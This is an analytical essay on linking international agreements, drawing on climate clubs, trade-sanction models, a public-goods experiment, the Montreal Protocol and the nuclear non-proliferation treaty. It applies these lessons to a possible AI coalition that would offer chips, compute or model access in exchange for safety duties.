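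In their summary of the study, Hagen and Schneider say that both Europe and the United States must belong to a climate club for trade sanctions to succeed. They also find that sanctions can leave the world worse off even when they enlarge the coalition, because the lost trade may outweigh the environmental gain. Lessmann and colleagues had found that the losses from distorted trade were only about a tenth of the gains from wider cooperation. The results probably differ mostly because of retaliation, which adds a second set of tariffs and keeps some countries out of the club. In a later article, *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions*, Hagen and Schneider (2022) argue that the threat of trade measures can help keep members in a global club but may undermine a small one.

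Letting outsiders set tariffs does not always reduce cooperation. In the model in *International Environmental Agreements and Trading Blocks* (Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, 2018), every country chooses both an emission tax and an import tariff, and stable agreements are larger than in the standard model without trade. The result may be more hopeful because countries in this model set tariffs as part of their general trade policy, not specifically to punish outsiders.

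The most detailed recent estimates are also fairly encouraging. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, used a model of world trade with many countries, industries and supply chains. Carbon taxes at the border achieved only 3.4% of the emissions reduction that the best possible worldwide carbon price could, which supports Nordhaus's doubts about them. A climate club achieved 33% of that reduction if the European Union founded it alone, and 68% if the United States and China were founders too. In both cases every country eventually complied, so trade remained free.

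That seems to contradict Hagen and Schneider's finding that Europe alone is too small to start a club, but they study whether countries would want to be members, while Farrokhi and Lashkaripour take the founding group as given and calculate what its penalties could achieve. Since every country complies in their results whichever group founds the club, a smaller group presumably achieves less because it can demand only a lower carbon price.

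### From tariffs to chips and AI models

Refusing to sell chips or give access to AI models is closer to a trade ban than to Nordhaus's tariff. Under American controls on chip exports, for example, the seller loses the sale and the government collects no tariff revenue. The $36.7 billion gain that provided most of the incentive to join in Nordhaus's example would have no equivalent, so the incentive would have to come from what outsiders lose. How much they lose depends on whether they can buy or build something nearly as good, much as a tariff's effect depends on how similar the goods are.

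Like an exclusive benefit, the penalty must be larger when the duty is more burdensome. Losing access to the best chips might easily outweigh the burden of testing models or reporting incidents, but a limit on AI development could be a far greater burden. It may help that the countries with the most to lose from such a limit are often the ones that most want chips, whereas in climate policy a tariff does not hurt a country more just because its emissions are expensive to cut. But the limit would also make the chips less useful, so a country that may not train larger models would have less reason to accept duties in return for them.

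High participation may not be enough either. Nordhaus left out the possibility that damage becomes catastrophic past some threshold, and said this would raise a different set of problems. His club of 13 regions at a price of $50 succeeds because each region's emissions add to the total gradually. If one of the two regions outside an AI agreement could cause the disaster the agreement was meant to prevent, the participation of the other 13 would provide much less safety.

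Outsiders could retaliate by withholding minerals or chipmaking equipment that members need. A single supplier that nobody can replace might do more damage than a dozen ordinary trading partners, so whether an AI coalition could safely make threats probably depends more on its share of the supply chain than on its number of members. A minimum-participation clause in the coalition's treaty would therefore have to require the main suppliers to sign. A few countries might be enough if they controlled every essential input, but even a much larger coalition could lose more from retaliation than it gained in safety if one essential supplier stayed outside.

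Repeated dealings could change these calculations, since a state that withholds one generation of chips will face the same countries when the next is ready. Sesmero and Evans (2022) reviewed the literature in *The potential of trade sanctions to overcome the small coalition paradox* and found very little research on how trade sanctions interact with other incentives, particularly when countries face each other repeatedly.

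## When does linkage shrink cooperation or leave countries worse off?

In the models described so far, countries decide whether to join an agreement that already includes a link. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2003) lets countries decide whether to link at all. Linkage can bring some countries into an environmental agreement while driving others out of the technology club attached to it, so the choice is not obvious.

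### Voting on the link

The model adds a vote before the usual two stages of joining and setting policies. Countries vote on whether to combine two negotiations, one about a public good such as cleaner air and the other about a club good such as shared research. If the vote passes, each country accepts or refuses a single joint agreement. If it fails, there are two separate agreements, and each country can sign both, one or neither. The countries are identical, and each can join or leave an agreement without the others' consent.

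Linkage requires a unanimous vote. Countries are cautious and do not yet know whether they will end up as members or outsiders, so each votes yes only if the worst payoff it could get with linkage is larger than the best it could get without it.

Carraro and Marchiori prove that when linkage enlarges the public-good coalition, the linked agreement never has more members than the club would have on its own. A country that signs for the club good must also accept a duty it would rather leave to others, and any country willing to do so would also have joined the club without the duty. Linkage will therefore often shrink the club while it enlarges the public-good coalition.

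Losing members may not hurt a technology club, because its firms' advantage over outside rivals shrinks as the club grows. In Carraro and Marchiori's model, each member's benefit therefore rises with membership up to a point and then falls. The club can't refuse newcomers, so it keeps growing past that point as long as outsiders find it worth joining. Attaching a duty to membership deters some outsiders from joining.

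### A benefit smaller than the cost of the duty

In the ten-country game, a payment of 7 brings every country 3, including the one that pays, so a country loses 4 by paying. Suppose a technology club also gives each member 3, however many members it has.

| | Separate agreements | Linked agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Countries in the club | 10 | 3 |
| Countries paying for safety | 3 | 3 |
| Payoff of each country that pays | 5 | 5 |
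| Payoff of each other country | 12 | 9 |
| Total | 99 | 78 |

Linkage fails here because access worth 3 does not make up for a loss of 4. The three countries that would have met the safety obligations anyway still meet them. The other seven give up the club and lose 3 each, and no country gains. The voters in Carraro and Marchiori's model would reject the link, since a country could get as little as 5 with it and as much as 12 without it.

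The missing 21 is the welfare lost by excluding countries from a good that members could have shared without losing anything. When a good is cheap to supply, it is attractive as a reward but wasteful to withhold. If the seven excluded countries had each needed a scarce chip, part of their loss would have been somebody else's gain, but with research results or software, most of the value would be lost to everyone.

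The amount of this waste depends on how many countries refuse the condition. When the club benefit was 5 in the earlier example, all ten countries joined, so the condition excluded nobody and caused no waste. Waste is therefore a weak argument against linkage in general, though a good one against conditions that many countries will predictably refuse.

Members can also reduce the safety duty. If they halve it, each member gives up 3.5 to bring every country 1.5. A country would then gain 2 by leaving but lose the club's benefit of 3, so all ten join. Each gets 14.5, for a total of 145, compared with 99 from separate agreements. Any duty up to three-quarters of the original would keep all ten in. This assumes that half the effort produces half the safety. That might be roughly true of the number of models a government tests, but half an inspection could easily miss the only serious problem.

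### A benefit that shrinks as countries join

Now suppose the club shares something scarce, such as time on a large computer, and each member's benefit is 9.5 minus the number of members. With no duty attached, the club grows to nine, because the ninth member gains 0.5 and a tenth would lose 0.5. With the duty attached, a country stays only if the club is worth at least 4 to it, so the club can have at most five members.

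| | Separate agreements | Linked agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Countries in the club | 9 | 5 |
| Club benefit per member | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Countries paying for safety | 3 | 5 |
| Highest payoff of any country | 9.5 | 15 |
| Lowest payoff of any country | 2 or 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Total | 73.5 | 137.5 |

The club has shrunk from nine members to five, but every country is better off. The five countries outside it now benefit from five safety payments instead of three. The total rises by 64, of which 46 comes from the additional safety and 18 from less crowding in the club, where five members now share 22.5 and nine previously shared 4.5.

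The vote passes, because the worst payoff with linkage (12.5) is higher than the best without it (9.5). Using the earlier notation, m(k) is a member's payoff from safety in a coalition of k countries and o(k) is an outsider's. Let b(k) be the benefit to each member of a club of k. If the safety coalition has s members and the club has c without linkage, and the linked agreement has u, countries vote for linkage when

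m(u) − o(s) > b(c) − b(u).

The left side is what a free-rider on safety gains by entering the larger coalition, and the right side is what a club member loses as the club shrinks. This version applies when members of the linked agreement do worse than outsiders, and when the best position without linkage is to receive the club's benefits while free-riding on safety. Both examples meet these requirements. For the crowded club, the left side is 8 − 9 = −1 and the right side is 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, so the condition holds. For the club with a fixed benefit of 3, the left side is 2 − 9 = −7 and the right side is 0, so it fails.

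In their conclusion, Carraro and Marchiori state as a prerequisite that the free-rider must gain by entering, which would mean that the left side must be positive. The crowded club is a counterexample, but their formula allows for such cases because a club that improves as it shrinks makes the right side negative too.

Cautious voting can also block a link that would help. If the benefit were 8.5 minus the number of members, linkage would enlarge the safety coalition from three to four and raise the total from 73 to 110. But a member of the linked agreement would get 9.5, the same as the best it could get without linkage, so it would have no reason to vote yes. Carraro and Marchiori suggest that majority voting would make the conditions less strict. This seems not to hold in their own model, because identical countries facing the same uncertainty would all vote the same way. Majority voting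 would matter if countries differed or knew which role they would have.

Dilution still limits what the crowded club can achieve, because it keeps half of the countries outside. The obvious remedy is to increase supply. If each member's benefit were 14 minus the number of members, the tenth country would still get 4, just enough to keep it in, and the total would reach 270. Existing members would also welcome each newcomer, because its safety contribution would give each of them 3, while crowding would reduce their benefit by only 1.

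### When countries want different things

Linkage can leave countries worse off when they value access differently. Suppose three countries value access at 5 and the other seven value it at only 2, and that access never becomes crowded. Only the first three would accept the safety duty to get access, so linkage leaves the safety coalition at three, and the other seven each lose access worth 2 to them. The total falls from 98 to 84. If a fourth country valued access at 5, the coalition would grow to four, and linkage would raise the total from 101 to 112. If a coalition misjudges how much a single country values access, linkage could therefore lower the total when it was expected to raise it.

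The effect of linkage also depends on which countries value access. A state with its own frontier AI developers would presumably have less use for foreign models than most states, but its safety obligations would matter most.

Yet differences between countries were the original reason for linking issues. Suppose one country would gain 5 from a trade agreement and lose 2 from a pollution agreement, while its neighbour would gain 5 from the pollution agreement and lose 2 from the trade agreement. Without side payments, each agreement has one opponent, so neither passes. If the two are linked, each country gains 3. The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett made this argument in 1979. Wigle and colleagues (1997), in *Trade and Environment*, simulated a bargain of this kind. Developed countries threaten trade measures to obtain better environmental management from developing countries,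 which offer environmental concessions in exchange for limits on developed countries' trade policies.

A coalition whose members want different things can offer several benefits and let each country join for its own reasons, but every addition to the package may deter some countries. Carraro and Marchiori cite work by Alberto Alesina and colleagues on a trade-off between a union's size and its scope, in which an agreement on too many issues attracts only a few countries. That work left out free-riding, so it probably understates how much a wider package can help hold members together.

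### All agreements or none

Countries can trade concessions across issues without a rule that they must sign everything or nothing. Conconi and Perroni (2002), in *Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations*, call the freedom to make such trades "linkage" and the rule "tie-in". In their terms, what Carraro and Marchiori call linkage is a tie-in.

Conconi and Perroni's model has three identical countries, which trade with one another and suffer from one another's pollution. Each sets import tariffs and a pollution tax, and unless a rule ties the two issues together, it can make agreements with different partners on each. A full agreement, covering all three countries and both issues, fails if one or two countries can gain from a different arrangement that the others cannot effectively counter.

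The table gives the payoffs in two of their examples. In the first, imports make up a large share of the traded goods that people buy. In the second, the share is small, and a country that stays out of the pollution agreement does more to undermine the other two countries' efforts.

| Arrangement | Large trade: leaver | Large trade: each other country | Small trade: leaver | Small trade: each other country |
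|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three cooperate on both issues | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| One leaves both agreements, two continue both | 0.642 | 0.695 | 0.923 | 0.866 |
| One leaves both, two continue only trade | 0.607 | 0.692 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| One leaves only the pollution agreement | 0.742 | 0.697 | 0.936 | 0.867 |
| All continue trade, none cooperates on pollution | 0.696 | 0.696 | 0.870 | 0.870 |

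When trade is large, the full agreement holds only with the tie-in rule, under which a country that leaves one agreement must leave both. Without the rule, a country can raise its payoff from 0.722 to 0.742 by leaving the pollution agreement and staying in the trade agreement. The other two accept this because they would get 0.697 if they kept cooperating on pollution and 0.696 if they stopped. With the rule, the country's payoff would fall to 0.642 if it left, so it stays.

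When trade is small, the same rule destroys an agreement that would otherwise hold. If one country leaves both agreements, the rule allows the other two only to keep cooperating on both issues, for 0.866 each, or to stop altogether, for 0.863. They keep cooperating, so the country that left gets 0.923, more than the 0.907 it had. Without the rule, the other two could keep their trade agreement and stop cooperating on pollution. They would get 0.868 each and the country that left would get only 0.859, so no country would want to leave both agreements. A country would also lose by leaving only the pollution agreement, because the others would stop cooperating on pollution and every country would get 0.870.

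These responses depend on very small differences in payoff. Two countries that gain 0.001 by tolerating a free-rider might punish it anyway out of anger, and a country that expected this would hesitate to leave.

Conconi and Perroni also tried 190 combinations of values for the importance of trade and the response to pollution damage. In 37% of them, the tie-in rule changed whether the full agreement was stable. It helped in nine out of ten of those cases and did harm in the rest. But the results depend on how countries divide the gains from cooperation. Under two other bargaining rules, the tie-in made no difference in the large-trade example. The harm in the small-trade example disappeared under one of these rules and remained under the other.

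Conconi and Perroni conclude that tie-in suits environmental problems that are small compared with the gains from trade, but is more likely to hinder cooperation on broad ones such as climate change. By analogy, an all-or-nothing rule would suit an AI coalition that offers valuable access in return for light duties. If the duties were heavy and the access only moderately useful, members might do better to stay free to respond on one issue at a time. Conconi and Perroni also describe a middle course, in which countries negotiate a separate environmental agreement and trade rules permit trade measures against countries that violate it.

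The effect of linkage may also depend on how the two issues affect each other. In *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, Spagnolo (1996) concludes that linking issues in a single agreement makes cooperation easier to enforce when the issues are independent, and easier still when they are substitutes, but harder when they are complements.

### Combined agreements in an uncertain future

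Governments link issues much less often than theory would suggest, according to a 2016 survey by the economist Giovanni Maggi, summarised in *The scope of international agreements* (Vaaßen, 2022). The usual explanation is that linked agreements are harder to negotiate. Trade and environmental experts have to understand each other's subjects, and there are more combinations of strategies to consider. If two separate agreements have four combinations each, a combined agreement has sixteen.

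Long, Richardson and Stähler (2019), in *Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements*, offer an explanation that does not depend on these costs. A country that signs a combined agreement usually cannot leave only part of it. Their example is Brexit. Britain would arguably have liked to keep free trade in goods with the European Union while ending the free movement of workers. This all-or-nothing rule discourages countries from leaving, but it can also trap them in an agreement that has turned out badly.

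In their model, two countries sign agreements on two issues before they know how either will turn out. Later, each country privately learns whether each issue is good or bad for it and decides whether to leave. An agreement ends for both countries if either leaves. Suppose that a good outcome is worth 10 to a country, a bad one is worth −4, and the two are equally likely. Outcomes are independent across countries and issues.

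With separate agreements, each one survives only if its issue turns out well for both countries, which happens a quarter of the time. Each agreement is worth 2.5 on average to a country, so the two together are worth 5. With a combined agreement, a country whose partner stays gets 20 if both issues turn out well for it and 6 if only one does. It leaves only if both turn out badly, so it stays three-quarters of the time. Allowing for the chance that the partner leaves, the combined agreement is worth 6 on average to a country, which is better than the 5 from separate agreements.

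If a bad outcome means a loss of 8, a country with mixed results still stays, but it now gains only 2. The combined agreement is then worth 4.5, less than the 5 from separate ones. Preventing an exit helps the partner, but the country that stays has to bear a larger loss. Linking becomes worse than separate agreements once the loss from a bad outcome exceeds about 6.7.

The formula in the 2019 paper would put the break-even point too low, at about 3.3, because it counts the loss from two bad outcomes even though a country would leave in that case and lose nothing. One of the paper's appendices uses the correct calculation, and the correction does not change the main conclusion that combining issues is worse when bad outcomes are severe enough. *Issue linkage versus ringfencing in international agreements* (Long, Richardson and Stähler, 2023) also concludes that separate agreements are better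 when uncertainty is large enough.

The 2019 paper also considers a range of equally likely outcomes. If each issue is worth 1 on average, a combined agreement is better as long as the worst possible loss on an issue is below about 2.07. A combined agreement has the best chance when the two issues are about equally likely to turn out well. If an issue that is almost certain to succeed is tied to one that is unlikely to, the first can fail because the second does. A coalition that already shares technology smoothly would take this risk if it made that sharing depend on an untested safety regime.

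Long and colleagues assume that one country's bad luck is independent of the other's. *Take one or more at a time?* (Stähler and Vaaßen, 2025) allows for shocks that hit both countries. Vaaßen's example is the turn towards protectionism that followed Donald Trump's election in 2016. The paper finds that shared shocks make separate agreements relatively more attractive. The likely reason is that a combined agreement is most useful when one country is tempted to leave and the other would be hurt by its departure. If an issue turns out badly for both countries, they may both be better off ending the agreement on that issue and keeping the other one.

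## What has linkage achieved in experiments and in past treaties?

A linked agreement can have more than one stable outcome. In the example of a trade ban, the ten countries could end up with full cooperation or none, and theory alone could not determine which. Experiments can at least show how people behave when they face that choice.

### An experiment with red and black cards

Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods*, had 600 undergraduates at two German universities decide, in groups of five, whether to make trade conditional on contributing to a public good. An earlier version, *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019), gives the details. In each round, every player handed in a red or a black card. Handing in a red card meant giving up 5 tokens so that all five players, including the contributor,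 received 2 each. A contributor therefore lost 3 tokens whatever the others did.

Each player also had a trading relationship with each of the other four, worth 1 token in some sessions and 3 in others. Without linkage, every player received the full trade payoff (4 or 12). With linkage, trade stopped between contributors and non-contributors but continued within each camp. The students saw only cards and payoffs, never the words "trade" or "public good". These were the payoffs with linkage:

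| Other players who contribute | Trade worth 1: contribute | Trade worth 1: don't | Trade worth 3: contribute | Trade worth 3: don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 | 17 | 14 |
| 4 | 14 | 13 | 22 | 13 |

A player does better by contributing once three others do if trade is worth 3, but only once all four others do if it is worth 1.

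A short formula gives this tipping point. Let g be the value of one trading relationship, f what a player saves by not contributing (here 3) and N the number of players. If k others contribute, a contributor trades with those k, and a non-contributor trades with the remaining N − 1 − k. Contributing pays if gk − f > g(N − 1 − k), or

k > (N − 1)/2 + f/(2g).

The right side is 2.5 or 3.5 for the students and 6.5 for the ten-country game with a trade ban, so a country in that game wanted to join only if at least seven others did. The right side is always more than half the number of other players, so someone who thinks the others are as likely to stay out as to join will also stay out. If g(N − 1) is smaller than f, no player gains by contributing, however many others do, and linkage is useless.

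The students played 25 rounds in five blocks of five. The first block was always unlinked, and before each later block the group voted on linkage under one of three rules:

- **One vote.** A single vote for linkage imposed it on the whole group.
- **Majority.** Linkage needed as many votes as there had to be contributors before contributing paid for everyone else (three when trade was worth 3, four when it was worth 1).
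- **Majority with commitment.** The same number had to vote for linkage, and those who did so had to contribute throughout the block.

Twenty groups played each combination of voting rule and trade value. The table gives results for the last block, and its final column averages over linked and unlinked groups.

| Trade value and voting rule | Groups that linked | Contributions with linkage | Contributions without | Average payoff |
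|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, one vote | 16 of 20 | 94% | 17% | 20.9 |
| 3, majority | 17 of 20 | 97% | 23% | 20.9 |
| 3, majority with commitment | 19 of 20 | 99% | 36% | 21.5 |
| 1, one vote | 15 of 20 | 72% | 18% | 11.8 |
| 1, majority | 8 of 20 | 90% | 22% | 11.3 |
| 1, majority with commitment | 15 of 20 | 100% | 25% | 13.1 |

Linked groups contributed far more than unlinked ones, but groups that vote for linkage may already be more willing to cooperate, which could explain part of the gap. The comparison between voting rules is less prone to this bias because the researchers set the rule.

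### How often trade broke down

Higher contributions did not always leave a group better off. If two of the five players contribute when trade is worth 3, the two contributors get 7 each with linkage and the other three get 15 each, for a total of 59. The same choices without linkage would give the group 95.

Under the one-vote rule, 19 of the 20 groups with the higher trade value tried linkage, and four of them failed to coordinate. All 20 groups with the lower trade value tried it, and about half failed. In the first block, before any of these 20 groups could link, 46% of their choices were contributions and their average payoff was 11.3. After all of them had linked, contributions rose to 58% but the average payoff fell to 10.8. After 15 of 18 failures, groups either voted for linkage again and failed again, or gave up on it.

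Commitment made linkage safer, but groups adopted it more slowly. At the first vote, only half of the committed groups with the higher trade value chose linkage, and only 40% of those with the lower one. By the last vote, these shares were 95% and 75%. The early reluctance is surprising because the commitment rule was designed so that voting for linkage could not leave a player worse off. However, a player who expects the others to choose at random does better by voting against linkage and then free-riding. In a later questionnaire, players in the commitment sessions who had never played the linked game expected others to behave much the same with and without linkage. Students were more likely to vote for linkage if the others in their group had contributed little in the first round.

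The majority rule without commitment did no better than the one-vote rule, so the experiment supports a minimum-participation clause only if the clause binds the countries that sign.

All the students had answered test questions correctly before they played, so misunderstanding the rules probably doesn't explain many of the failures. It is much harder to estimate how often governments would fail. The experiment may make coordination look too hard, because the players did not know who the others were, whereas governments can talk for years before they sign anything. In other respects it made coordination too easy, because the players were identical and nobody could disguise a black card as a red one. Nobody could break a commitment either, but a government can sign, collect the benefit and carry out only half the duty.

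Barrett and Dannenberg also chose payoffs at which linkage could work, and they leave open whether climate change meets that condition. They do not call the failures trade wars, because they guaranteed free trade to groups that did not link. If trade had been insecure to begin with, the unlinked game would have been less attractive.

### The Montreal Protocol

*Trade Effects of Environmental Agreements* observes that scholars often discuss environmental clubs as a promising idea without real examples, although many environmental treaties contain trade provisions. The best known of these treaties, the Montreal Protocol, limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other ozone-damaging chemicals once used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. It took effect in 1989, after at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

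Members banned imports of CFCs from nonmembers, and later banned exports of CFCs to them and imports from them of certain products containing CFCs. Members could exempt a nonmember that showed it was meeting the treaty's limits, so the penalty fell on countries that kept using the chemicals, whether or not they had objected to signing.

Poorer countries with low consumption could delay their cuts by ten years. In 1990 the members also agreed on a fund, financed by industrialised countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. About two dozen countries signed in 1987, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

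The best evidence that the trade rules led countries to join is a 2015 study by the economist Ulrich Wagner, which estimated how one country's decision to adopt a treaty affects others. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, Wagner showed that early adoption by some countries caused others to follow because of the trade restriction. The tipping-point formula predicts this pattern.

A rival explanation is that substitutes for CFCs became cheap, so countries gave up little by joining. Wagner's finding counts against the simplest version of this, in which each country joined once its own costs had fallen far enough, regardless of who else was in. But when a large market abandons CFCs, manufacturers have more reason to develop and mass-produce alternatives, which makes switching cheaper for everyone. Countries could then follow one another into the treaty even without a trade ban. The fund also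 gave poorer countries a reason to join that was unrelated to trade.

Cheap substitutes would also have made the trade threat more effective. In the ten-country game, halving the cost of the duty from 7 to 3.5 lowers f from 4 to 0.5. A country would then want to join once five others had joined, instead of seven. Both mechanisms probably mattered, and the treaty's success is weak evidence about whether a trade ban could have persuaded countries to accept a much more costly duty.

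Barrett and Dannenberg give a second example, MARPOL, the international agreement to limit oil pollution at sea. It introduced a technical standard for oil tankers, and coastal states had their own reasons to close their ports to ships that did not meet it. A tanker that can enter few ports is of little use, so the standard became more attractive as more countries adopted it.

### Civil nuclear assistance for giving up the bomb

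The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a closer parallel to AI access, because it offers members a powerful technology that could help them break their promises. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. In exchange, they can expect cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy, which the IAEA Bulletin (2005) describes as part of a system of "rewards and benefits". The idea goes back to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" in 1953.

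*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) tested the effects of civil nuclear assistance using more than 2,000 bilateral cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, raised the likelihood.

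In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of assistance, which earlier studies had left out. They found a link between the pursuit of weapons and projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers the production and reprocessing of reactor fuel.

That result is narrower than Fuhrmann's, and the difference matters for any similar bargain. If only certain kinds of help are dangerous, suppliers can withhold those and offer the rest, but if training and research reactors are dangerous too, there may be no safe reward to offer. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist whose research had focused on sensitive assistance, was among those who replied to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010).

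Causation is hard to establish here. A country that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for reactors. In a companion study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that suppliers used assistance to strengthen three kinds of country: allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies. Countries in the last group are likely to have dangerous neighbours, which also gives them a reason to want nuclear weapons.

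Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper the growth of weapons capacity in developing countries. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* accepts that nuclear energy programmes carry a risk, but says few have led to bombs largely because governments feared this outcome and intervened to prevent it. If so, the risk of offering civil nuclear cooperation as a reward depends on how closely suppliers monitor its use.

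None of this evidence is quite a test of linkage. Fuhrmann's data begin 18 years before the treaty, and many of the agreements involved countries that had not accepted its duties. A proper test would compare countries that received assistance on the treaty's terms with similar countries that were offered none. It would also need to account for other reasons to give up nuclear weapons, such as an American security guarantee or a neighbour's willingness to do the same. About 190 countries belong to the treaty and only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but civil assistance may explain only a small part of that outcome.

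### Suppliers that helped outsiders

The reward was never fully exclusive. India, which has not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor Canada supplied for peaceful use. According to the NTI (Nuclear Threat Initiative), an American research organisation, the United States then led efforts to set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporters coordinate their rules, but within months of the test it was also interested in cooperation agreements with Israel and Egypt, neither of which had ratified the treaty. This helped persuade Congress to set stricter conditions for nuclear cooperation in 1978.

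Those conditions closed the gap only temporarily. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, exempted India from its rule against supplying countries that do not put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. India gained access to foreign reactors and fuel without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. The IAEA also gave technical assistance to countries outside the treaty between 1997 and 2007, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO.

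Excluding outsiders also had a free-rider problem. A supplier that helps an outsider gains a sale or an ally, while every country shares the added risk of proliferation. The suppliers had to reach an agreement among themselves before they could make the reward exclusive, and they made an exception even to that agreement when a large supplier wanted closer relations with India.

When the IAEA's board cancelled or suspended some projects in Iran, several developing countries, including Indonesia, Cuba and Venezuela, complained that its assistance programme was becoming a political tool, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*. Western diplomats replied that the board could not support projects that might contribute to proliferation. Iran's defenders regarded the assistance as a right, and it is awkward to attach conditions to a benefit that members see that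 way.

### Trade offers in alliance negotiations

Existing treaties are a biased sample because they leave out offers that failed to produce one. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, addressed this by adding original data on failed negotiations to a database of European alliance treaties. He then used matching, which compares cases that are alike in other recorded respects, to test whether an offer of trade cooperation made agreement more likely between 1860 and 1945. He estimates that such an offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. He also found that trade provisions made the resulting alliances more credible.

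That is a large effect, but matching can only account for recorded differences. Negotiators may bring up trade when they already sense that a deal is close, in which case the offer would be partly a sign of success. Poast's later book on alliances puts more weight on other factors. According to a review roundtable published by ISSF, the book argues that negotiations tend to succeed when the parties agree on whom they would fight and how, and to fail when their war plans clash, especially if a country has an attractive alternative to the alliance.

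Alliances also pose a different problem from AI safety. Allies can refuse to defend a country that has not signed, so the main benefit is already exclusive, and the trade offer only needs to improve a fairly good bargain.

### Premium, leakage and verification compared

| Case | Exclusive benefit and cost of the duty | Leakage | Checking the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student experiment | Trade worth up to 4 or 12, against a net cost of 3 | None | Perfect |
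| Montreal Protocol | Trade in CFCs, and money for poorer members; the duty became cheaper | Some smuggling | Production and trade records |
| Oil tankers | Entry to ports, against the cost of a compliant ship | Low if most ports take part | Inspection in port |
| Nuclear treaty | Reactors, fuel and training, against giving up the bomb | Substantial | Inspections, which can miss secret sites |
| Alliances, 1860–1945 | Trade concessions, against a promise to fight | Depends on other trading partners | Often only when war comes |

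Linkage works better when the premium is larger relative to the duty. In the experiment, tripling the value of trade cut failures under the one-vote rule from about half to about a fifth. For the ozone treaty, the ratio of premium to duty improved over time because the duty became cheaper. In the nuclear case, the ratio can worsen when it matters most, because a country whose rival is arming finds it harder to forgo a bomb, while the value of a research reactor stays the same.

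Leakage also had different causes. CFC smugglers evaded rules that their own governments supported, whereas supplier governments themselves made the nuclear exceptions. Better customs checks can reduce smuggling, but they can't stop a supplier government from making an exception for a friendly country.

Compliance is easiest to verify when inspectors can check it at the point where the benefit is granted. A port inspector can examine a tanker and refuse it entry on the spot. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections at its declared sites while running a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. A duty to submit an AI model for testing before release could work somewhat like the tanker rule, since the tester has the model in hand. A promise not to train a dangerous model would be harder to verify, because the training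 could be hidden as Iraq's programme was.

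## Which AI benefits can be kept from outsiders, and what safety duties could they pay for?

Members of the Montreal Protocol withheld trade in one group of chemicals and some products containing them. An AI coalition could offer a wider range of rewards: chips, rented compute, ordinary use of AI models, early use of models that are good at cyber-defence, model weights (a model's trained parameters), a share of AI companies' revenue, or safety research.

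### Who has the compute

Chips and rented compute are promising rewards because a few countries and companies hold most of them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of global AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. It draws on data on AI chip clusters from the research group Epoch AI, which gave similar American and Chinese shares for May 2025.

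China's share is lower in newer figures. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share is still growing, and the United States took 78% of the new compute in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are less powerful.

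The newer estimates track chips through customs records, so they are not strictly comparable with the older ones, but they probably cover more of the total. The blueprint's chart covers the United States, China and the rest of the G7, and adds up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents (a unit of compute based on a widely used Nvidia chip). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million.

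Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Only 32 countries have data centres suitable for advanced AI development, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), and American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

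### Seven possible rewards

| Benefit | Who controls it | Ease of excluding outsiders | Does one user leave less for others? | Value to a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip companies and the governments that license exports | Fairly high, despite smuggling | Yes | High, if it has power and engineers |
| Rented compute | Cloud companies | High if they check customers, low under current rules | Yes | High, with nothing to build |
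| Ordinary model access | Developers | Moderate | Slightly | High, but most states already have it |
| Early cyber-defence access | Developers and their government | High while users are few | Slightly, but each user adds risk | Possibly high, for a short time |
| Model weights | Developers | High until a copy escapes | No, but running them takes compute | High, with less dependence on a supplier |
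| Share of revenue | Companies and tax authorities | Complete | Yes | The amount paid |
| Safety research | Researchers and developers | Low once published | No | Shared with everyone |

**Chips.** A licence to buy chips is worth less than the chips, because the buyer still has to pay for them. The access premium therefore includes only the chips' value above their price.

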